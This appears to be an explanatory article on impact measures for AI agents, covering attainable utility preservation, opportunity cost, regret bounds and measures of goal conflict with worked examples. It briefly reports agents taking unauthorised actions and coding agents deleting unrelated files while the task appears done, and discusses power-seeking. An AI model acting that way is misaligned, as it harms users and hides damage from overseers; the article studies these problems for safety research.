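# Opportunity cost and attainable-utility tradeoffs in impact measures for AI agents

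## Goals, attainable utility and the problem of side effects

An impact measure is a rule for scoring how much an artificial agent changes the world, or changes what anyone can still achieve in it. AI safety researchers subtract this score from the agent's task reward so that the agent does the task but favours methods that leave most other things alone. The idea developed within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The best-known impact measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), scores an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue goals other than its task. Tradeoffs between goals are central to the subject because an agent that moves towards the best outcomes for one goal usually moves away from the best outcomes for another.

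### What the task reward leaves out

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the paper that set out AUP, begins with a robot assistant in a factory whose designers make a mistake in its reward. If the mistake sends the robot to the wrong part of the building, the designers can correct the reward and the robot will then go to the right place. But if the mistake leads the robot to smash an expensive machine that could make many kinds of widget, the machine can no longer make any of them, whatever reward the designers write next.

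Turner and colleagues treat this as a game in rounds. The designers supply a reward function and the agent optimises it, then the designers look at the result and supply a better one. They judge the agent by its total regret, which is the reward it failed to collect over all the rounds under the correct reward function. Nobody has yet managed to write that function. An agent can do badly in the first round and still have low total regret, provided it has not ruined the later rounds.

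A reward can be faulty even when everything in it is sensible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water on the quickest route. The reward depends only on moving the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over even if that saves only a moment. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that was not part of the stated task. The designer wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but the reward specified only the task.

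Penalizing a robot for breaking vases is easy, but there are many kinds of "vase", as Amodei and colleagues put it. The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which built small test worlds for such problems, calls writing out all these constraints by hand "both labor-intensive and brittle". The list also grows as the agent becomes able to affect more of the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of the goal "cure this person's cancer", which a powerful system could satisfy by killing the patient along with every cell in her body. So the designer adds a clause against killing, then one against imprisoning people, then one against making them unhappy or less free.

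*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains the problem of side effects by splitting the reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and designers tend to get it roughly right because they are thinking about the task. The second covers how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task, and it is harder to specify because it has to deal with everything else that could happen. The paper connects this difficulty with the frame problem, an old problem in AI in which a description of an action has to state what the action changes and also everything it leaves unchanged.

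It is reasonable to hope that a general penalty on impact can stand in for that missing part, because very different jobs have similar side effects. Amodei and colleagues point out that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also expect side effects to be negative on average, since people have arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves and a disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. That assumption fits ordinary rooms and factories, but it would be a poor one in a burning building. Lindner and colleagues call a penalty on large changes a "coarse approximation" to the missing part of the reward, and they note that some impact is neutral or even good.

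Side effects occur in real AI agents as well as in thought experiments about robots. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on the same 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the model did something the user had not authorised, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. Among runs that achieved the goal, the figure was still 12.8%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers the same pattern in coding agents and calls it "harmful success". The agent completes a harmless request but deletes unrelated files along the way, and the user sees that the job is done and has no reason to look further.

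Not all side effects come from a faulty reward. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the rate reached 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% on the others, which suggests that the models guessed wrong about what the user meant. Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would remain even if the agent followed the optimal policy for the reward as written. These are the side effects that changing the reward can be expected to fix.

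### States, rewards and discounting

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent is in a state *s*, a full description of the situation, and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy *π* specifies an action for every state the agent might meet. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each state or, in some papers, to each pair of state and action. Writers on this subject use "reward function", "utility function" and "goal" interchangeably, though other fields distinguish them. Here, too, the three mean the same thing, and serving a goal means collecting its reward.

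The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by *γ* to the power *k*. With *γ* at 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives on the next step and about 0.35 if it arrives in ten steps. A reward of 1 on every step forever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − *γ*), or 10 when *γ* is 0.9. Turner and colleagues mostly set *γ* at 0.996, which raises this total to 250 and makes their agents give distant rewards much more weight.

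The value of a state for a goal is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from there:

V_R(s) = the maximum, over all policies π, of the expected sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀ = s.

The action value Q_R(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action *a* and then follows the best policy for *R*. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2021), describes it as how good your prospects for a goal are after you take a particular action from your current state.

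Suppose that *γ* is 0.9 and that the goal "make widgets" gives a reward of 1 for every step the factory robot spends at the widget machine, which is three steps away. A robot that sets off at once gets no reward until it arrives and 1 per step from then on, so the value of its present state for this goal is *γ*³/(1 − *γ*), or 7.29. The action value of a step towards the machine is also 7.29. It is 6.56 for standing still and 5.90 for a step the wrong way, assuming the robot then heads straight for the machine.

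### Attainable utility

The attainable utility of a goal is its value in the sense just given: the highest expected discounted reward the agent could still collect from a given situation if it began to pursue that goal now. The definition applies even if the agent never pursues the goal. The robot in the example will keep carrying crates, which is its task, rather than pursue widgets.

So the widget goal has received nothing so far. Under the robot's actual plan it can expect nothing in future either. Its attainable utility is nevertheless 7.29. Now suppose the robot takes a short cut and knocks over the cabinet that controls the machine, beyond repair. Reward received so far stays at zero and so does reward expected under the plan, while attainable utility drops from 7.29 to zero. If the designers decide next week that they wanted widgets after all, that drop is what they will care about,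 and neither of the other two figures would have warned them. (For the goal that an agent is actually pursuing the gap closes, since a perfect planner expects to get the most it can.)

Armstrong and Levinstein had come close to this idea. One of their proposals takes a large collection of utility functions and checks that switching on the AI doesn't noticeably change the expected value of any of them. But the test measures expected utility in the world as it will actually run, so a machine that nobody was going to use could disappear without changing the expected number of widgets.

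### Opportunity cost

The term "opportunity cost" has an older use in economics. Henderson, in an encyclopedia entry for general readers, defines the opportunity cost of a resource as the value of its next-highest-valued alternative use. The opportunity cost of an evening at the cinema is the money you spend plus the pleasure of the book you would otherwise have read at home. The forgone alternative can be the larger part. In Henderson's example, a year at a state college takes $4,000 in tuition, $8,000 in government subsidy and $20,000 that the student could have earned by working. The total cost is $32,000, and the student bears three quarters of it.

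Here the same person does the choosing and the valuing. In *Cost and Choice*, Buchanan (1969) holds that the cost that influences a choice exists only in the chooser's mind, and nobody else can bear it. Other people may suffer losses after the decision. Buchanan calls these losses "choice-influenced" cost and holds that they result from the decision and never cause it.

In work on impact measures, opportunity cost is the attainable utility that one goal loses when an action raises another's. Turner and colleagues observe that someone who goes hiking cannot reach the airport as quickly, and that time spent reading their paper is time not spent learning woodworking. In the factory, suppose the crate store is three steps away in the opposite direction from the widget machine and yields reward at the same rate. One step towards the crate store raises the crate goal's attainable utility from 7.29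 to 8.10 and lowers the widget goal's from 7.29 to 6.56.

The robot has given up nothing under its own reward function, so an economist might say that the step had no opportunity cost for it. The loss is in how well the widget goal can be achieved. That goal may be nobody's current aim, or it may be the aim of a worker on the next shift, so calling this loss a cost is closer to Buchanan's choice-influenced cost than to opportunity cost as he understood it. There is also no single "next best" alternative, because every goal one could specify has its own gain or loss, in its own units.

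### Impact as a change in what people can get

Armstrong and Levinstein concede that everything an agent does or fails to do rearranges particles, and that the differences compound with time. This is a problem for measuring impact by counting what has changed, which would otherwise be a simpler approach. They suggest tracking millions or billions of well-chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and requiring that the AI's presence make little difference to them.

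The main difficulty is then choosing the variables. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell a warning about an AI which works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be a tiny effect by comparison. Amodei and colleagues give a more ordinary example, noting that a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents it.

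In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) instead starts by asking why people think some things are big deals. A traffic jam is a big deal to a commuter who is late and to hardly anyone else. Learning that the sun will not explode would be momentous to someone who grew up expecting it to, but it is no news to the rest of us. The impact of an event therefore depends on who you are, your situation and what you expected. Turner's answer is that people feel an event as impactful when it changes how well they think they can get what they want, which is their perceived attainable utility in the vocabulary above.

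An event's effect on people's goals can differ greatly from the number of objects it changes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral dissertation, gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. Nothing breaks and the card moves perhaps a metre, so counting changed objects would make the event about as significant as nudging a chair. The card's owner, unable to find it at the shop, would consider it more significant. Conversely, if stars that nobody could ever reach swapped places, the physical change would be immense, but nobody would lose anything.

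Turner's account rests on introspection about thought experiments, and it won't fit everyone's intuitions. A taxi driver who hears a passenger's address changes all their plans for the next half hour, but one fare may be as good as another. If so, the address has no impact on the driver under Turner's account, and anyone who uses "impact" to mean a large change of plans will disagree. The account seems stronger as a guide to design than as psychology, because designers want to prevent changes that people would mind, and people wouldn't mind if the stars were shuffled.

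It also suggests how an agent might avoid harm without knowing what people want. The traffic jam matters only to people trying to travel, but an exploding sun would matter to almost any agent on Earth, whatever its goals. An agent could detect such broad damage by checking how its actions affect its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, even if none of them is the right one. In the factory example, Turner and colleagues expect a robot that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary objectives to often preserve its ability to achieve the correct one.

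However, the argument has a gap, because people mind losing their own abilities but the robot calculates its own. Filan raised this with Turner on AXRP, pointing out that when a robot breaks a vase, the owner loses the ability to put it on the table. Turner granted that convenience was a big part of the reason for using the robot's abilities, since designers know what actions a robot can take and a human's are hard to write down. As a partial defence, he argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, there is a limit to how far people's prospects can fall. The limit holds only where the robot's abilities are a fair guide to people's, and Turner himself gave the counterexample that a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

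## Why choosing for one goal costs another

The factory robot's step towards the crate store made it more able to achieve one goal and less able to achieve another. Turner proved that an environment has this kind of opportunity cost exactly when some state has more than one "possibility", which means the agent has a real choice at some point.

### Possibilities

A possibility describes one way the agent's future could go. It lists the agent's total discounted visits to each state, given a starting state and a fixed policy. A visit *k* steps after the start counts as *γ* to the power *k*, the same discount that applies to rewards. Turner calls this list a state visit distribution in his dissertation. If the world is partly random, the totals are expected values. They always add up to 1/(1 − *γ*), because the agent is in exactly one state at every step.

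Turner illustrates opportunity cost with a world of three states. A centre state connects to a purple state and a green state, and the agent can move both ways along each connection. It can stay in purple or green indefinitely, but it can't stay in the centre.

With *γ* at 0.9, an agent in the centre has four possibilities. If it goes to purple and stays there, the tallies are 1 for the centre, 9 for purple and 0 for green. If it moves back and forth between the centre and purple forever, they are about 5.26, 4.74 and 0. The other two possibilities are the same with green in place of purple. There are only four because a policy, as defined here, takes the same action every time the agent is in a given state. By a standard result, the agent can do as well with such policies as with any others.

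*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses these records to simplify the calculation of value. The total for each available possibility is the sum of every state's tally times the reward in that state, and a goal's attainable utility is the highest of these totals. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step in purple and nothing elsewhere, the four totals are 9, 4.74, 0 and 0, so its attainable utility at the centre is 9.

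Some possibilities are never strictly the best for any goal. For example, if the agent could also stay in the centre, it would have no reason to move back and forth between the centre and purple, because it could do at least as well by staying in whichever of the two gave more reward. Leaving such possibilities out of the calculation doesn't change any goal's attainable utility.

### Why every real choice has a cost

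The proof is short if actions have deterministic outcomes. Suppose that two actions lead to different states, A and B, and consider a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step in A and nothing anywhere else. An agent in B needs some number of steps *k* to reach A, so the goal's attainable utility in B is only *γ*ᵏ times what it is in A, or zero if A can't be reached from B. Since *γ* is below 1, the goal's attainable utility is strictly higher if the agent chooses A. By the same argument, a goal that gives reward only in B has strictly higher attainable utility if the agent chooses B. Whichever action the agent takes, one of these goals therefore has lower attainable utility than it would have had under the other action.

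Suppose some state has two possibilities. Then two policies starting there produce different sequences of states. In the last state before the sequences diverge, two actions lead to different next states, so the argument above applies. If every state has only one possibility, all the actions in a state lead to the same next state. The agent then "makes no meaningful choices", as Turner puts it, so no policy can do worse than any other.

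The comparison has to be between the effects of different actions, rather than between attainable utilities before and after an action. In a ring of three states, where each state has a single one-way exit to the next, the agent has no choices. With *γ* at 0.9, each forced move from the first state to the second raises the attainable utility of "be in the second state" from 3.32 to 3.69 and lowers that of "be in the first state" from 3.69 to 2.99. No action is responsible for these changes, since every action would have had the same effect.

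The tradeoff remains when actions have random outcomes. Turner's dissertation shows that if two actions give different odds of reaching the next states, they differ in attainable utility for almost every goal. This means that if a reward function is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that the two actions have exactly equal attainable utility is zero.

For either of the two actions, one can also construct a goal that does better under that action than under the other. Whatever number is assigned to each state, some reward function has those numbers as its attainable utilities. Its reward in each state is that state's number minus *γ* times the highest average number that any action can achieve at the next step. Assigning high numbers to the states that the first action makes more likely, and low numbers to the rest, therefore gives a goal that does better under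 the first action. Swapping the high and low numbers gives a goal that does better under the second.

The theorem alone is of very little use to a designer. A robot incurs an opportunity cost whether it steps left instead of right or smashes a machine. Even if the agent could move between any two states in one step, it would still take a step to reach a goal located somewhere else. To distinguish the sidestep from the smashed machine, the designer needs to know how large the losses are and how long they last.

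### One way out of purple

In the three-state world, suppose one goal gives a reward of 1 per step in purple and another gives 1 per step in green. At the centre, each goal has an attainable utility of 9, because the agent can arrive one step later and then collect a reward on every step. Moving to purple raises the purple goal's attainable utility by 1, to 10, and lowers the green goal's by 0.9, to 8.1, because green is now two steps away.

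If the agent can no longer leave purple after entering it, the purple goal is still worth 9 at the centre and 10 in purple. The green goal is also still worth 9 at the centre, but it is now worth 0 in purple.

An agent that receives only the purple reward would make the same move and collect the same reward whether or not the door locks, so it has no reason to care which happens. If its designers meant to write "green", they can correct the mistake after a short delay, but only if the door hasn't locked.

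### Far-sighted agents

The difference between the two worlds grows as *γ* approaches 1 and the agent becomes more far-sighted. Raw values all grow with 1/(1 − *γ*), which makes them hard to compare across discount factors. Multiplying them by (1 − *γ*) puts them on a common scale, where a reward of 1 on every step forever always has a value of 1. The table gives the green goal's loss when the agent moves from the centre to purple.

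| *γ* | Green goal at the centre (raw) | Loss with the exit open (raw) | Loss with the exit open (scaled) | Loss with the exit removed (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.996 | 249 | 0.996 | 0.0040 | 0.996 |

With the exit open, the raw loss is *γ* and the scaled loss is *γ*(1 − *γ*), which approaches 0 as *γ* approaches 1. Removing the exit raises the scaled loss to *γ*, which approaches 1.

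Both patterns also hold in worlds with more than three states. Turner's results imply that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then no goal's raw attainable utility differs by more than 1 between them, however high *γ* is. If every state in a world can reach every other, each goal's scaled attainable utility becomes the same everywhere as *γ* approaches 1. But if an action removes some of the long-run patterns of behaviour available to the agent, and each removed pattern was the best one for some goal, then the scaled loss, averaged over random goals, stays above zero even in that limit.

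Even a reversible action can remove most of a goal's value if undoing it takes long enough. If the way back from purple took a thousand steps, then at a *γ* of 0.996 the green goal would keep less than 2% of its value. The limit only helps if the agent is far-sighted compared with the time it takes to undo the action. For people waiting for the result, a long enough delay can be as bad as an irreversible change.

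Turner also bounds the regret of an agent that can reverse its effects and is corrected later. He measures regret as the value lost compared with the best policy, divided by the gap in value between the best and worst policies. If a supervisor replaces the agent's policy after *t* steps, when the agent can certainly return to its starting state within *k* more, its regret is at most 1 − *γ*^(*t*+*k*), whatever the true goal is. With fifteen steps in total, the bound is about 6% at a *γ* of 0.996 and 79% at 0.9. The result assumes a supervisor who can install the best policy for any goal, which Turner calls "obviously unrealistic".

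No such guarantee exists when the agent must begin with an irreversible choice. In Turner's example, whichever branch the agent takes first, regret is as large as possible for some goal, and later correction can't reduce it. One branch leaves more options open, but the worst case is equally bad on both. Turner therefore gives up worst-case regret as a criterion. Measuring the losses across many different goals, rather than only the largest loss, does distinguish the two branches.

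### Time, resources and irreversible change

The simplest source of opportunity cost is that an agent can't be in two places at once. While the factory robot walks to the crate store, it isn't walking to the widget machine. This kind of opportunity cost is a delay, so it matters less to a more far-sighted agent. If *γ* could equal 1, it wouldn't matter which place the agent visited first.

Another source of opportunity cost is the use of resources. *Towards a New Impact Measure* explains that resources an agent dedicates to its own goal are no longer available for other goals. Suppose the factory has ten sheets of steel, each enough for one widget or one crate, and the widget goal gives a reward of 0.1 per step for every widget on the shelf. With all ten sheets, the robot can eventually collect 1 per step. Each sheet it turns into a crate permanently lowers this maximum by 0.1. If new steel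 arrived every morning, making a crate would only delay the widget reward.

An irreversible change can also make a goal unattainable all at once, as the locked door does, even if it uses up nothing of value. When the robot knocked over the control cabinet in the factory, it consumed almost no resources, but the attainable utility for the widget goal fell to zero.

One large project can hinder other goals in several of these ways. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives the example of an agent that turns the planet into paperclips. Undoing this would take a long time, and nobody would ever recover the free energy. Painting some cars pink is low impact, but filling the universe with pink cars is high impact because it leaves so little else to do. These two projects differ more in scale than in kind, so a designer who wants to discourage only the larger one needs to measure the degree of impact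 rather than just ban a type of action.

### When most goals gain or lose together

Many events raise or lower attainable utility for most goals at once, with little tradeoff between them. A cash windfall helps with almost anything a person might want to do. Someone transported to the moon without equipment could achieve almost nothing, except for unusual goals such as dying quickly. In noughts and crosses, most goals require the game to continue, so a move that ends it early makes most of them unattainable. These events change the agent's power, which is its attainable utility averaged over a wide distribution of goals.

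*Towards a New Impact Measure* draws the same contrast between two kinds of software improvement. Tuning an algorithm for the current task does little to help the agent with most other goals, whereas developing a powerful optimisation method that works on almost any problem helps it with nearly all of them.

An agent may gain power in order to incur an opportunity cost later. Turner compares this to a consumer earning money to spend it. In an exercise for readers, he describes someone who wins the lottery, spends most of the money on a majority stake in a logging company, and sees the company go under two months later. Winning makes the person better able to achieve most goals. Buying the stake makes them better able to achieve goals related to logging and less able to achieve most others, though perhaps not by much while they can still sell. When the company fails, the money they invested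 is lost for every goal, including logging.

### The attainable utility landscape

Turner uses the term "attainable utility landscape" for the attainable utilities of many different goals taken together. In his example, a group of people choosing where to settle look at how fertile the soil is, how easily they can get drinking water and whether there are goods to trade. Each of these indicates how well they could pursue some goal there. Hills full of ore add little to the landscape if the settlers have no tools to reach the ore. Cultivating the soil raises one part of the landscape, and polluting the river lowers another.

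If the sea floods a forest, a physical description lists the trees now under water, while a description of the attainable utility landscape records that survival has become harder for deer and easier for fish. The change differs between them because what is attainable depends on the agent and what it can do. It also depends on what the agent knows, since an agent computes attainable utility from its own beliefs. If it is wrong about where a door leads, it will be wrong about the landscape too.

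A capable agent that pursues one goal without restraint would tend to make attainable utility high for that goal and low for almost every other. That would be very good for the designers if they had specified the right goal, but otherwise the right goal would probably be one of those with low attainable utility.

### How much the landscape reveals

Turner proves in his dissertation that, in deterministic worlds, a list of attainable utilities leaves out almost nothing about how the world works. The three-state world shows how the proof works. We can assign one goal to each state, with a reward of 1 per step in that state and 0 elsewhere, and calculate each goal's attainable utility from every starting state with *γ* at 0.9.

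| Goal pays only in | Starting in purple | Starting in the centre | Starting in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Centre | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Green | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

A reader could draw the map from this table alone. In the purple row, the highest value outside purple is 9, so the centre must be one step from purple, and *γ* is 9/10. Green's value is 8.1, so it is further away. An agent gets purple's own value of 10 by collecting 1 on every step, so it must be able to stay there. The centre's own value is only 5.26, so the agent must leave and come back. Both colours have a value of 4.74 for the centre goal, which is 0.9 times 5.26, so both must lead into the centre. If the agent could no longer leave purple, the purple column would show zeros for the centre and green goals.

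The table determines the transition structure, meaning which states lead to which, but not the names of the actions or whether two actions do the same thing. Turner proves that one goal per state is always enough in a deterministic world, and that the complete set of possibilities contains the same information.

The reader of the table has to know which rewards produced which values, because different rewards can produce the same value. In Turner's example, *γ* is 0.5 and three states have values of 1.5, 1 and 1.4. The 1.5 could come from a reward of 1 followed by a move to the state worth 1, or from a reward of 0.8 followed by a move to the state worth 1.4.

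This means the designer of an impact measure could in principle describe everything an agent can do by tracking enough goals. A real environment has far too many states for each to have its own goal, so any practical list of goals is only a sample and could miss some of what the agent can do.

The equivalence fails when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an agent can go to either of two states with certainty, or take a gamble that sends it to one or the other. The average of two values is never higher than the larger of them, so the agent never needs the gamble, whatever its goal. Turner points out that neither the odds nor the existence of the gamble therefore affects the attainable utility of any state. Action values would reveal the gamble, because they also cover actions that the best policy would never choose.

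### Learning about the world from an agent's choices

A related result does cover random worlds, and it starts from what an agent does instead of from attainable utilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of several sub-goals in sequence. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. They prove that the agent's policy then determines every transition probability *P* in its environment, with an error of at most

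√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The method relies on choices between incompatible goals. In a simple version from *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that an action leads to a certain state by letting the agent choose between the goal that exactly *r* of *n* attempts succeed and the goal that exactly *r* + 1 do. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If the true chance is 0.34 and there are nine attempts, a perfect agent picks the larger number until *r* reaches 3 and the smaller one after that, which places the chance between 0.3 and 0.4. Because these goals can require particular actions, they make the agent take a gamble that a goal about states alone would never require.

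If a transition has probability 0.5, an agent with *n* = 50 and *δ* = 0.1 would reveal that probability to within about 0.11 under the bound of Richens and colleagues. The bound of Lu and colleagues reduces this error to about 0.04 and requires the agent to perform well only on goals that test that transition.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their method in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result requires goals that look more than one step ahead, because an agent that is perfect at goals it must achieve on the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

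The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A real agent also probably knows some parts of the world better than others. Lu and colleagues prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level on all goals, if the goals can be arbitrarily long. They note that an agent can succeed at its tasks with a completely wrong model of the parts of the world that those tasks don't involve. But an agent that has to estimate how much its actions hinder other goals needs to know about those parts too.

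## Measuring how far two goals conflict

Almost every choice lowers attainable utility for some goal, so a designer needs to know how much two goals conflict as well as whether they do. In the three-state world the conflict is easy to see, because an agent that stays in purple can never be in green. Elsewhere the conflict may be partial, and it may depend on where the agent starts or what other agents are doing. Researchers have several ways to measure conflict, all of them incomplete.

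### One agent with two goals

Suppose an agent has to serve two goals, R₁ and R₂, and collects the reward for both on every step. Its combined goal is then R₁ + R₂. Let V(R) stand for the attainable utility of goal R from the agent's current state. Turner proves a lemma, which he credits to unpublished work by Jacob Stavrianos:

V(R₁ + R₂) ≤ V(R₁) + V(R₂).

The proof is that the best plan for the combined goal collects some R₁ and some R₂, but no more of either than a plan devoted entirely to it would.

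The right-hand side is what the two goals would get if each had the agent to itself, and the left-hand side is the most they can get by sharing it. The difference is a natural measure of tension, which is the degree to which one course of action can't serve both goals. (The lemma is only an inequality, so using it this way is an interpretation and not part of Turner's result.)

shortfall = V(R₁) + V(R₂) − V(R₁ + R₂)

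The shortfall is zero exactly when some plan is best for both goals. In the three-state world, with *γ* at 0.9 and the agent in the centre, the purple goal and the green goal are each worth 9. A goal that gives a reward in either place is also worth only 9, because the agent can't be in both at once. The shortfall is therefore 18 − 9 = 9, the full value of either goal. The purple goal conflicts less with a goal that gives a reward only in the centre. Separately they are worth 9 and 5.26, and together they are worth 10, since the agent can spend every step in one state or the other, so the shortfall is 4.26.

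Tension is greatest between a goal R and its exact reverse, −R. Their rewards cancel in every state, so the combined goal has a value of zero. The highest value an agent can achieve for −R is the lowest value it can achieve for R, with the sign changed. The shortfall is therefore the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent can achieve for R.

The shortfall also has a practical meaning when the designers are unsure which goal they want. Suppose that purple and green are equally likely to be the right goal. An agent that finds out before it moves can expect 9. An agent that never finds out can do no better than 4.5, by picking a colour and hoping. Turner calls this difference the value of reward information and proves that it is never negative. For two equally likely goals it is always half the shortfall. (In mathematical terms, attainable utility is a convex function of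 the reward. The dissertation has "concave" at this point, which is a slip.)

However, the shortfall is a poor guide to lasting damage. The shortfall at the centre is 9 whether or not the door out of purple locks behind the agent. But an agent that goes to purple and learns the right goal on arrival can expect about 8.15 if the door is open and only 4.5 if it has locked.

Once the agent is inside purple, the shortfall is 10 + 8.1 − 10 = 8.1 with the door open and 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 with the door locked. The conflict disappears when the door is locked because the green goal's attainable utility is already 0. An agent instructed to keep tension low could therefore succeed by ruining one of the goals, which is a good reason for an impact penalty to track each goal's attainable utility separately.

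The shortfall also depends on the units of reward. If the designers cut the purple reward to 0.1 per step, the purple goal is worth 0.9, while the green goal and the combined goal are each worth 9. The shortfall drops from 9 to 0.9, although the agent has the same options and the same plan is still best for each goal. Adding a constant to the reward in every state does not change the shortfall, because the constant cancels out.

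### Regret as a share of what was at stake

Turner's proportional regret, which appeared earlier in his bound on the cost of late correction, avoids the problem of units:

proportional regret = (best value − value under the policy) / (best value − worst value).

All three values are for the same goal and starting state. The result is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. If every policy does equally well, Turner sets the result to 0.

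Simpler definitions of regret change when the designers rescale or shift the reward, though they shouldn't. Consider an agent that moves back and forth between the centre and purple forever. For the purple goal this is worth 4.74, which is 4.26 less than the best policy. If the designers multiply the reward by 10, the loss becomes 42.6. Dividing the loss by the best value gives 47% in both cases. But if the designers instead add 1 to the original reward in every state, every policy is worth 10 more, and the same loss of 4.26 is 22% of the new best value of 19.

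Neither change affects how the policies rank. Proportional regret stays at 47% because multiplying the reward scales the numerator and denominator equally, and an added constant cancels out in both.

The same rescaling fixes the problem with the shortfall. If we divide each reward by the difference between its best and worst values before adding the two goals together, the shortfall always lies between 0 and 1. It also equals the lowest total proportional regret that any single policy can have for the two goals. For purple and green, the shortfall is 1. For purple and the centre, it is 0.47, because moving back and forth has no regret for the centre goal and a proportional regret of 0.47 for the purple one.

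This makes goals comparable only by assuming that the full range of each matters equally. A goal with a few seconds of someone's time at stake gets the same weight as one with a life at stake. The two reward functions can't correct this because their units are arbitrary, so someone has to decide how much each goal matters.

The range also depends on the starting state. Once the agent is behind the locked door in purple, the best and worst values for the green goal are both zero, so every policy from then on has a proportional regret of 0 for that goal, even though it has become impossible. To register the loss, the designer has to measure regret from the centre, before the agent chooses.

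### When a goal and its reverse are both possible

Reversing a goal swaps its best and worst policies. The agent that moves back and forth loses 47% for the purple goal, so it loses 53% for the goal of avoiding purple. Turner proves that the two figures always add up to 100%, provided the agent's choices affect how well the goal is achieved.

Turner's no-free-lunch theorem follows because two numbers that add up to 1 can't both be less than a half. If the designers can rule out neither a goal nor its reverse, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value for one of them. This holds even if the reverse goal is in different units or has a constant added, because neither changes proportional regret. In his example with two states and a goal for each, a very far-sighted agent that alternates between the states loses exactly half for each goal, which is the smallest worst-case loss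 any policy can achieve.

The theorem applies whenever the agent has a real choice and the designers know only that the reward in each state lies between two limits. Doing nothing is also a policy, so the bound applies even to the most cautious agent.

Using average regret instead of the worst case doesn't help either. If the designers consider every goal exactly as likely as its reverse, every policy has an average proportional regret of one half, because the regrets of each pair add up to 1. By this measure, a factory robot that smashes the widget machine does no worse than one that walks around it, because the possible goals include one that favours a smashed machine.

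This result undercuts the hope that caution alone will protect an unknown goal. It assumes that the agent follows a policy fixed in advance and never learns which goal is right. If somebody corrects the robot next week, a robot with the machine intact has more options, so the two robots are no longer equal. The case for preserving attainable utility under this much uncertainty therefore depends on someone correcting the agent later, or on the agent learning the right goal in some other way.

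Designers usually know more than the theorem assumes. A factory owner may be unsure how many widgets to make, but probably isn't considering the goal of destroying every widget. Without the reverse goal, the bound of one half no longer holds. A weaker bound still holds for any two conflicting goals, since at least half of the total regret must fall on one of them. For purple and the centre, every policy loses at least 24% for one goal or the other.

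### Two robots and a corridor

When each goal has its own agent, the agents may interfere with or help each other. *Game-theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a forum post on work that Turner supervised, adapts the shortfall to games, in which several players each choose an action and the combination of actions determines what everyone gets.

Suppose two factory robots, A and B, share a corridor. Each can either tidy it or not. If neither tidies, each gets a reward of 1. Tidying lowers a robot's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. In the table, A's reward comes first.

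| | B tidies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tidies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each robot gets 1 more by skipping than by tidying, whatever the other does. So both skip and get 1 each, although both would have preferred that they both tidy. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individual incentives that leave everyone worse off. *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to language models giving long-winded answers to users who wanted short ones.

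The post compares three totals: the players' combined reward in the actual outcome, the highest combined reward in any single outcome, and the sum of what each player would get in its own favourite outcome. The first can't exceed the second, and the second can't exceed the third. In the corridor game, when both robots skip, the totals are 2, 4 and 6.

The post attributes the gap between 2 and 4 to poor coordination and the gap between 4 and 6 to misalignment. The misalignment gap is the same shortfall as before, but measured over the outcomes of a game instead of an agent's possibilities. It is zero if some outcome is every player's favourite, which is always the case when all players receive the same reward.

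The term "coordination" doesn't fit this game very well. The robots understand each other perfectly, but they miss out on the total of 4 because each does better by skipping. Most people would call that a conflict of interest.

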